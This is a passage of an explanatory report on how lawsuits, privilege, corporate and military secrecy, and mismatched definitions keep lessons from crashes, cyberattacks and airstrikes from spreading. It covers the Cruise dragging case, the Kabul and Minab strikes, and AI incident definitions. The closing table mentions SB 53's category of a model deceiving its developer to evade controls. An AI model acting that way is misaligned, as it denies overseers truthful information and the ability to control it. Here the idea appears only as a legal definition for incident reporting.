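The competitive argument is harder to judge. Tesla has a point that competitors could use software versions and crash descriptions to assess its progress. Safety researchers want this information for nearly the same reason, so it would be difficult to release it in a form useful only to them. But other companies' experience suggests that the harm from publishing narratives is tolerable. Waymo competes directly with Tesla's robotaxis and has detailed data of its own, yet it publishes its narratives, and Tesla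 now does the same for its robotaxis.

The comparison with General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota is weak because, when a carmaker's report is based on a customer's complaint, its narrative may contain little worth hiding. The sources here also don't measure how much disclosure has harmed any company, so some may have lost an advantage without outsiders noticing.

Companies also have reason to fear misleading comparisons. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) divided about 800,000 robotaxi miles by 14 reported crashes, which gives one crash per 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for average drivers. The mileage was an estimate, and the federal crash count includes slight contacts that a human driver might never report.

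Tesla made fair comparisons even harder by withholding the crash narratives, because the number of crashes was public anyway. Readers could count 14 crashes but couldn't tell whether the robotaxi had hit something or been hit in each one. If Tesla wanted fairer comparisons, publishing the narratives and the exact mileage would have helped more than keeping them secret.

The strongest reason to withhold a lesson may be that other companies get most of the benefit. Suppose six companies each have one useful lesson, and releasing it costs a company $1 million in lost advantage but saves each of the other five $500,000. If all six release their lessons, each gains $2.5 million and loses $1 million, leaving it $1.5 million better off. But each company saves $1 million by keeping its own lesson secret, whatever the others do, and if all six do that, none of them gains anything.

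Real companies have some incentives that this example leaves out. A competitor's fatal crash can damage public trust in the whole industry, so companies have a reason to help each other avoid one. Still, the example helps explain why the companies shared so little even though all twelve interviewees saw the benefits of sharing. A rule that applied to every company would remove the advantage of staying silent. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give it a chance to reconsider whether companies should be allowed to withhold entire narratives.

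## How do lawsuits affect what is recorded and released?

Companies worry that opposing lawyers, as well as competitors, will read their internal documents. After a serious failure, lawyers for the people it harmed can demand those documents, and a frank account of what went wrong may be the most damaging one. US law affects whether anyone writes that account and who gets to read it.

### Discovery and privilege

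Discovery is the stage before a US trial in which each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The other side can use an engineer's email admitting that the team knew about a fault, so discovery discourages people from writing lessons down. It also discourages sharing, because a document is easier to find once it has circulated. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records, so not writing a damaging document is safer than trying to delete it later.

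Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the other side can still obtain a car's sensor logs, but perhaps not the analysis that an expert wrote for the company's lawyers.

In principle, legal privilege should make it safer for a company to write a lesson down. But the company can lose that protection by showing the document to outsiders, so privilege discourages sharing. When lawyers doubt that a court will uphold the privilege, they may also discourage writing the lesson down.

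### What happens to reports on cyberattacks

The best evidence on this comes from computer security. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. After an attack, companies often call a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators so that legal privilege might cover their work.

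None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. When investigators wrote one, lawyers often edited it heavily. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want a report to call a particular server vulnerable.

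Lawyers worried most about recommendations, because if an investigator lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, a later victim can point to the other six. Many lawyers therefore preferred to pass on advice by phone. Investigators objected that staff forget spoken advice or leave the company, and that technical teams need a written recommendation to get money for repairs. Insurers, who could compare failures across many companies, almost never received written findings.

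A court decision that favored disclosure led lawyers to record and share less about security failures. After hackers stole data on 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank's lawyers supervised an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, whose report explained which defenses had failed and what to fix. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing. It ruled that the bank would have needed much the same report without a lawsuit, and noted that technical staff and managers had received copies. Lawyers responded by limiting who saw such findings and by commissioning fewer reports. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of the investigations they oversaw had produced a written report before the ruling, and at most a quarter did afterward.

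The remaining reports are also unrepresentative, because lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good. Anyone studying the written record would therefore see too few of the worst failures.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or exactly what causes it. They also did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more attacks later. Investigators have a commercial interest in making recommendations, and some lawyers dismissed these as marketing for further services. But the lawyers had little reason to invent a habit of avoiding reports, so their admissions are fairly convincing.

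### Vehicles and AI

No comparable study covers self-driving companies or AI developers. The pressure on vehicle companies should be stronger in one respect, because a lawsuit may be almost certain after a death. Most cyberattacks never lead to one, and Schwarcz and colleagues think the lawyers exaggerated the risk. Suppose a frank report would add $2 million to the cost of a lawsuit. If one incident in 50 leads to a suit, the report's expected legal cost is $40,000, which a modest safety improvement could justify. If a suit is almost certain, the expected cost is close to $2 million.

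In other respects, a vehicle company has less freedom to avoid a written record. Its engineers have to find the fault to fix the product, and a recall requires a public description of the defect. The cybersecurity interviews also suggest that companies can continue ordinary engineering work despite legal risk. Courts seldom protect security tests done before an attack, yet most interviewees thought that companies still ran them because the benefits were so large.

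An AI developer whose model causes harm may be in a similar position to a company that has suffered a cyberattack. In both cases, the evidence is mostly digital, outside experts may investigate, and no established recall system requires the company to describe the defect. The findings on privilege therefore probably apply better to AI developers than to carmakers, though this is a prediction based on how the law works.

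### Protective orders and settlements

A protective order is a court order that limits who can see material handed over in discovery and how they can use it. A company can get one by showing good cause, for example that the material contains trade secrets. The order blocks sharing, though it makes handing over documents less risky and doesn't discourage companies from keeping written records. An expert who learns from Company A's files why its software failed may be unable to warn Company B, even if B's cars have the same fault.

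Confidential settlements also stop lessons from spreading, though they do little to discourage companies from recording them. The company pays, the injured person agrees to keep the terms and sometimes other information secret, and the case ends before the evidence reaches open court. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash, on undisclosed terms. Other developers know about the erased tracking history because the NTSB investigated, which a private settlement could not prevent.

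### Repairs after an accident

Companies may also fear that fixing a fault will look like admitting it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company makes a change that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use the change to prove negligence or a defective design. The rule is meant to let companies act on a lesson, and it doesn't discourage them from writing the lesson down or sharing it.

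However, the rule only limits what a jury may hear, so the other side can still obtain documents about the repair in discovery. A court can also admit the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. Federal courts have often held that the rule protects the repair but not the investigation that led to it. A company can therefore change its software with some confidence that the change won't be used against it, but still worry that a memo explaining the change will be.

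The rule covers only changes made after the crash in dispute. Suppose a robotaxi crashes in January, the company corrects the software in March, and a car without the update crashes in May. The rule keeps the correction out of the January victim's case but not the May victim's, because the company made the correction before the May crash.

Federal appeals courts have also generally held that the rule does not cover repairs made by someone other than the defendant. This gives companies a small legal reason to keep a fix private. If a company shares a fix and a competitor adopts it first, a victim could cite the competitor's car as proof that a safer design was possible.

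### The Cruise crash

The most detailed public example of these pressures in automated driving is a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. The Nissan driver fled.

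Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to explain the car's behavior. Cruise released both firms' reports in January 2024 in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services (Cruise, 2024).

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, but it traced the dragging to an error in how the software located the impact. The software relied on her tracked position just before the collision. Tracking had become intermittent as she tumbled, and the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

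After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so it set off to find a place to stop, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped only when the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not track them.

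Other developers can simulate a collision in which a car loses track of a person just before impact and check whether the car stays still afterwards.

### What Cruise told regulators

A Cruise engineering director worked out that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in a company chat channel at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise met with officials later that day. But Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after impact, even after senior leaders had learned otherwise.

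Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video and answer their questions, without pointing out the dragging. The results varied:

| Officials | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video kept cutting out at a meeting on October 3, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Most Cruise staff at the October 3 meeting recalled playing the full video. The DMV says the footage ended at the car's first stop. Cruise did not mention the dragging |
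| CPUC | Cruise left the dragging out of a phone call on October 3. Its employee recalled offering to show the video; the CPUC's analyst denied this. Cruise sent the video on October 19 |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video played properly on October 3. Officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed it |

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, although the Standing General Order required a description of events after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the deputy general counsel was one of the people responsible for approving it. Notes from a preparation meeting earlier that day recorded her view that the car's movement was the "biggest issue candidly." The paralegal filed the second report without a lawyer's review, stating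 that there was nothing new. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its third report, on November 3, after GM urged it to.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators at Cruise, but found that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It would pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise can avoid prosecution if it meets certain conditions for three years (Claims Journal, 2024).

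NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Cruise also had to meet with the agency every quarter (Transport Topics, *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*). Cruise maintained that it had acted in good faith (Products Liability Law Reporter). It offered the CPUC $75,000, and the commission later approved a penalty of $112,500.

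The fines were small compared with the other consequences. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, 2023, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. It also cut about a quarter of its workforce (Fortune, 2024). The case gave other companies a strong reason to report crashes to regulators promptly, but less reason to write candidly about the causes.

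### Why the report became public

Quinn Emanuel's report carries a privilege notice on every page. Cruise had good reason to withhold it because, according to Smart Cities Dive, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were both investigating. Some employees had begun their chat messages with "ACP," apparently for attorney-client privilege. One did this when asking whether the pedestrian was under the moving car.

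Cruise had several reasons to release the report, and few companies have all of them at once. On January 12, 2024, a CPUC judge ordered Cruise to attach the report to its settlement proposal by the end of the month, and Cruise published it on January 25. Cruise also needed to regain the trust of the DMV, which controlled its driverless permit. It had much less to gain from secrecy by then, because regulators already had the video and the public knew about the dragging.

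The release was useful to other developers because Cruise attached Exponent's engineering analysis. Quinn Emanuel's assignment excluded the safety of the cars, so from its report alone, companies would mainly have learned how to deal with regulators. The attached analysis omitted some technical details as confidential business information but still included the explanation of the dragging.

Even so, the client influenced what the public could learn. GM and Cruise jointly hired Quinn Emanuel, yet Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. Many people may also know the report only through inaccurate summaries. Luu compared it with five news stories and suspected that four were written by people who had not read it.

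### Do lawsuits uncover lessons?

Lawsuits can also bring out facts that a company would never volunteer, because courts can enforce discovery and injured people have a financial reason to pay experts to search for a fault. Without the lawsuit against Capital One, its customers would probably never have obtained Mandiant's report. The prospect of a large award also gives companies a reason to prevent the next failure.

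*Benavides v. Tesla* supports part of this argument. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and struck a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

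Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sought the data the car had recorded, which Tesla said it could not find. The plaintiffs' experts then examined the car's Autopilot computer and found that it had sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data within minutes of the crash, then deleted its own copy. Tesla later located the package on its servers and denied hiding it deliberately. The car recorded the crash automatically, so fear of liability did not prevent the recording, but getting the data from Tesla took a lawsuit with skilled experts.

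In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and the driver 67 percent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict and refused to order a new trial.

The evidence reached open court partly because Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had changed its software many times by then. Other carmakers can learn from the verdict that a jury blamed the company as well as an inattentive driver, but their engineers would need the trial evidence to learn what to change. A large award could persuade companies to make their systems safer, or simply to settle sooner.

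Schwarcz and colleagues propose a way to keep the pressure of lawsuits on companies without discouraging them from investigating. A new legal privilege would protect a company's work after a cyberattack, even if it shared the results with insurers or regulators. In return, the company would have to publish standardized facts about the attack, which victims could use in court. For vehicles, an equivalent rule might protect the engineers' analysis but require the company to release the sensor data and software version. The rule's value would depend on how much detail companies had to publish, since the protected analysis would often contain the lesson other developers need.

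## What does military secrecy do to strike investigations?

The US military already has something like the arrangement that Schwarcz and colleagues propose, but only for accidents. When a military aircraft crashes, investigators work out the causes in a confidential inquiry and publish the facts from a separate one. When a strike kills civilians, the command involved usually conducts a single inquiry and often classifies the findings. Other organizations learn about such strikes mostly from journalists, leaks and lawsuits.

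### Two inquiries after an aircraft crash

In the Air Force, whose procedure is typical, a safety investigation board looks for the causes of a crash and recommends ways to prevent another. It can promise witnesses that the service won't use their statements to punish them or hand those statements to anyone suing over the crash. This protection, called safety privilege, also covers the board's analysis, findings and recommendations. The board passes the factual evidence, such as flight data and maintenance records, to a separate accident investigation board, which interviews witnesses again without that promise.

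| | Safety investigation | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent the next crash | Give a public account and preserve evidence for lawsuits or discipline |
| Witnesses | Can speak in confidence | Have no promise of confidentiality |
| Recommendations | Yes | Normally none |
| Readers | Military staff who need it for safety work | Families, courts and the public |

The privilege is strong. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* that companies sued over a pilot's ejection equipment could not use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain confidential statements from the safety inquiry.

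Inside the service, the privilege removes much of the fear that stops people from reporting mistakes. A mechanic who skipped a step can admit it, and the Air Force can correct the checklist for every squadron. The services firmly believe that witnesses would be less candid without the privilege. That is plausible but hard to test, since they have no similar set of crashes investigated without it.

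A civilian drone maker can read that a military drone lost power and crashed, and what the accident board thought caused it. But it can't read what the safety board thought would prevent another crash, which is what an engineer most needs to know. The services can share privileged findings with the aircraft's manufacturer so that it can fix a defect, but a competitor whose drone has the same defect can't get the findings through this channel.

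A strike that hits the intended building does not count as an aircraft accident, even if the building turns out to be a school, so the military usually investigates it under a different procedure. This is often Army Regulation 15-6, which can lead to discipline. Witnesses therefore lack the protection that encourages candor, and there is no second report for the public to read.

### Why classified findings don't travel

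Classification legally restricts government information to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. US officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage its release could do to national security. A whole report is classified at the level of its most sensitive part. A sentence about two databases that don't exchange data may be harmless, but if it appears in a report that also describes what a drone's camera can see, few people will read it until somebody writes a separate version of the report.

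Officers in another command may have the right clearance and still never see the report. They also need a reason to read it, access to the network that holds it, and some way of finding out that it exists.

Software suppliers need cleared staff and secure premises to see classified information, and even then they normally see only what their contract requires. Anthropic's AI model Claude was part of the targeting software that the US military used in its 2026 war with Iran. After a US missile hit an Iranian school, Amnesty International USA complained that Anthropic's chief executive had told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's AI to select targets. A supplier without that information can't check whether its product contributed to the error.

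A marking that forbids release to foreigners often keeps even close allies from reading the findings until someone removes it. Civilian engineers have to wait for declassification, which by default comes after 25 years for records of lasting historical value, with some exceptions. By then, any software involved will probably be long out of use.

The executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. But outsiders can seldom tell when officials have broken this rule, because they would have to read the classified report to find out.

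### The Kabul strike

On August 29, 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. Surveillance teams had followed the car for about eight hours, believing the driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine relatives, including seven children. The drone was remotely piloted, and people made every judgment about what the video showed.

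The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks, and its most senior general called it "righteous." The Pentagon admitted the mistake on September 17, a week after a New York Times investigation traced Ahmadi's movements on the day of the strike and found that the suspected explosives were probably water containers.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike. The full report stayed classified, but Said summarized it for reporters that November. He found no violation of law and attributed the error to poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. A child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, though he thought this was easy to miss at the time. The recommendations included assigning someone to challenge the team's assumptions and checking more carefully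 for civilians before a strike.

Any organization where several people watch the same video feed could apply this lesson, and the summary revealed little about how US drones work.

The evidence behind it took longer to emerge. After the New York Times sued, the Pentagon released about 25 minutes of drone video in January 2022. A year later the newspaper published 66 partly redacted pages, also obtained through a lawsuit, of an earlier investigation by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. The pages showed that analysts suspected civilian casualties within minutes and had concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead. They also showed that people took ordinary behavior, such as carefully loading the car, as evidence of a bomb. That detail makes "confirmation bias" specific enough to train people against, but the public did not see it until 16 months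 after the strike.

### What the military's own files contained

The Kabul strike drew unusual press attention. In December 2021, the New York Times reporter Azmat Khan published *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, which examines what happens after less famous strikes. Khan and the newspaper obtained, through lawsuits, the military's confidential assessments of 1,311 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018.

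The military judged 216 of the reports credible. Its investigators visited the site in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. None of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing, and few included any attempt to identify root causes or lessons.

Khan also visited nearly 100 places where strikes had reportedly killed civilians. The military had blamed 4 percent of the cases it accepted on misidentification, which means mistaking civilians for fighters or a civilian building for a military one. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Those sites were not a random sample, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But a gap this large suggests that the military was underestimating one of its most serious problems, partly because it relied on its own video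 instead of asking people on the ground. Secrecy made this harder to correct because survivors couldn't see the military's assessments and dispute them.

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, reached a compatible conclusion with official cooperation in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022), a study Congress had ordered. McNerney and colleagues found that the military's investigations of civilian harm had considerable weaknesses and that practices varied by region. Too few people worked on the problem full time, and the department was not organized to analyze trends across incidents. Commands preparing for a large war against a capable enemy were not ready to deal with civilian harm.

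These two reviews suggest that classification may not be the main barrier. An officer with every clearance could have read all 1,311 files and found few lessons in them. No office was dedicated to comparing the good lessons and passing them on. RAND recommended creating a center for civilian protection to do some of this work.

### The civilian protection center

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a reform plan the day RAND's study came out. The resulting program, which the Pentagon launched later in 2022, called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence followed in 2023, and federal law requires the Pentagon to maintain it. According to the Daily Herald, the center's job is to collect best practices and train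 military leaders to use them, while other staff worked alongside commanders to refine their targeting.

The center was supposed to carry lessons between commands. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that it gave basic training to 212 people from Central Command, Africa Command, the intelligence agencies, the State Department and elsewhere. In January 2025 it had 40 staff and expected to be fully operational by the end of the year.

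The new administration decided to end civilian protection work so that commanders could concentrate on "lethality." By the end of 2025 the center had nine staff, seven civilians and two members of the military, and officials told Turse in July 2026 that the number had not changed. The center also scrapped its database of civilian harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The officials said the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents, including the one in Minab.

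The loss of the records has already had a visible effect. In May 2026 the commander of the Iran war told Congress that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The same day, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the military had stopped funding a database that could have helped corroborate them (The Intercept, 2026). The inspector general also concluded that the cuts had left the military unable to protect civilians adequately.

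Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. Some of those officials had built the program, so they are not neutral. The center also had little time to show results. But the cuts clearly removed people whose job was to remember earlier mistakes.

### The Minab strike

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, reports at least 157 deaths, most of them children, though counts differ.

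A Tomahawk flies to a location that people have chosen, and military commanders approve the targets, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. But the commanders planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir that uses AI to combine intelligence and propose targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that strikes hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days.

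The school building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the compound by October 2016 and a soccer field at the school by August 2017. The school also had a website. Yet two people briefed on the early findings told CNN that Central Command prepared the strike coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (CNN report carried by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

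A US government intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019 using a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody corrected the record.

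That official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder notes that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and that in 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The general lesson that old target records are dangerous had been available inside the government for years.

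In July, CNN reported a second failure. Its sources said the platform used to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). Three people told CNN about the alerts, as Common Dreams also notes.

The two reports can both be true, since software can flag a record as old without containing the analyst's note that the building is now a school. But the remedies differ. If the missing link was the main problem, the military should connect its databases. If officials ignored the alerts, better connections might only have given them one more to ignore, and the software should instead block a target until someone has checked it.

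A third safeguard, target vetting, was optional. Commanders can request it before a strike to check whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

Without an official report, even simple facts remain uncertain. According to The Decoder, the old record labeled the building a naval facility. One person told the Washington Post that the military had identified it as a factory, and another suggested officials might have confused it with a nearby arms depot. Two Israeli officials said in the same article, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that nobody had cross-checked this target with Israel's military. It is unknown whether Israel had better information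 about the building.

### Human error or too much reliance on AI?

In early accounts of the strike, former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed human failures rather than AI. They told the news site Semafor in March that the intelligence was wrong before any AI processed it (Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026)).

Six months later, Bartenstein and Karra published a more complicated account in Bloomberg, *Inside the U.S. 'Kill Chain' That Destroyed an Iranian School* (2026). Officials described a "cascade of preventable failures." President Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. Contributing problems included gaps in the information about the site, cuts to civilian protection staff and overreliance on AI.

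Former officials still told O'Connor in November that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, because people can rely too much on software that works as intended. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. A system built for that purpose may not slow down when a record is doubtful.

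Faster strikes can also multiply the harm from existing errors in target records. Suppose one record in 500 wrongly labels a civilian building as military, and nobody catches these errors. At 50 strikes a day, the military would hit a wrong building about once every ten days. At 1,000 a day, with equally accurate records, it would hit about two every day. To keep mistaken strikes to one every ten days, reviewers would have to catch 95 percent of the errors while handling 20 times as many targets.

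I think the evidence best supports a combination of these explanations: 

the record was wrong because people had failed to update it, and the software helped them act on far more records in less time. Public reporting has not established whether Maven proposed this particular building, so the AI's share of the blame is still uncertain.

The choice of explanation affects who acts on the lesson. A finding of "human error", like the one about Uber's operator in Tempe, can reassure a command that trusts its own analysts. "Overreliance on AI" is too vague to act on unless somebody explains which checks people stopped doing because the software seemed dependable.

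### What Central Command changed

Central Command has acted on at least part of the lesson. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes Bloomberg's September reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

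These changes show that secrecy doesn't stop all transfer, since Palantir evidently learned enough to alter its product. If other commands receive the same version of Maven, they will benefit from the new checks without reading any report about Minab. Updating shared software may be the quickest way to spread a lesson through a large organization.

Maven can flag a suspicious record, but it still can't correct the official database, so a person must investigate and fix the error. A new warning is also a weak remedy if CNN's sources are right that officials bypassed the old ones. None of the reported changes clearly prevents a commander in a hurry from bypassing warnings again.

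The Pentagon may also have too few people to check whether the changes work. The GAO found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions as of February 2026, the month of the strike (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

### The unreleased inquiry

The military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school, an official told the Associated Press, whose reconstruction appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer. By March 11, the New York Times was reporting a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CNN reported that the military delayed a review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence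 review into Iran school strike*.

In July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings on the Iran school strike and a plan to prevent another. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It gave the same answer in November, more than eight months after the strike, and had still not formally accepted responsibility, though it had admitted its mistake in the Kabul strike in 19 days.

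In the meantime, other militaries and weapons developers have had to work from press reports. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how a Ukrainian drone developer was already drawing conclusions in March about the dangers of semi-autonomous warfare, months before the public knew about the bypassed alerts.

Leaks have since provided enough detail for a provisional lesson. A correction stored in one tool never reached the database that people acted on, and users could dismiss warnings that the data was old. Civilian companies can test for the same fault. Cruise's robotaxi, for example, relied on a map that mislabeled the edge of a lane, so a robotaxi company might check whether its staff's corrections reach the maps in its cars. But the company would be relying on anonymous sources for its account of the strike, and couldn't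 tell which failure mattered most.

### The military case for secrecy

The case for secrecy is much stronger for a strike than for a car crash, because a military has enemies who will study its mistakes. A full report on Minab could reveal how the United States chooses targets, what its satellites can see and how long a building can go without review. Iran was still attacking US forces in November, so it could use that information immediately. Even the lesson alone has some value to an enemy, because a government that knows US target records are years old might move its weapons into buildings those records list as harmless.

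Investigations also take time. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told Congress in May that this one was complex because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. The satellite images of the dividing wall cast doubt on that description, but an inquiry into a large attack may well have to reconstruct many people's decisions. Publishing too early could spread a wrong explanation.

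These arguments justify withholding details such as sensor performance and the names of sources, but they are less convincing as reasons to release nothing. Said's summary of the Kabul review gave the causes and recommendations while the full report stayed classified. The Pentagon's scientific advisers also published a short unclassified summary after Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Once newspapers had described the unlinked tool and the bypassed alerts, official silence did little to hide those weaknesses from Iran, though confirming them would still have shown Iran which reports were accurate.

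Officials may have other reasons for silence. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and in November a member of Congress cited it in an article of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. A frank account of the ignored warnings would help other commands, but it could also help people seeking to hold officials responsible. Corporate lawyers who advise against a written report have the same worry. But a court can order a company to hand over its analysis, whereas judges usually defer to the government about what would endanger national security.

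## Why can failure records from different sources not be combined?

Failure records from different sources usually cannot be combined because the sources disagree about what to include, what to count as one event and how to label it. Secrecy keeps many failures out of public view, but thousands of others are public, in crash files, incident repositories and counts of people killed in war. An engineer needs only one good report to fix a fault, but finding out how common the fault is, or whether companies are learning to avoid it, takes many reports, and a single organization rarely has enough serious failures to study.

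### What counts as an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares five definitions of an incident. Two come from repositories: the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which collects "incidents and controversies" involving AI and other automation. A third comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that also monitors AI incidents in the news. The other two are in the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a new California law on the most advanced AI models. The definitions differ most clearly on near misses.

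| Definition | What it covers | Near misses? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: "AI incident" | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part | Yes |
| AIAAIC: "incident" | A sudden crisis, loss or disruption that the public learns about and that did harm or could have done | Yes |
| OECD: "AI incident" | One or more events in which an AI system leads to injury, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No |
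| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | No |
| SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | Only the deception, if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it |

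New York has since adopted California's definition, so the two states should at least collect the same kinds of event.

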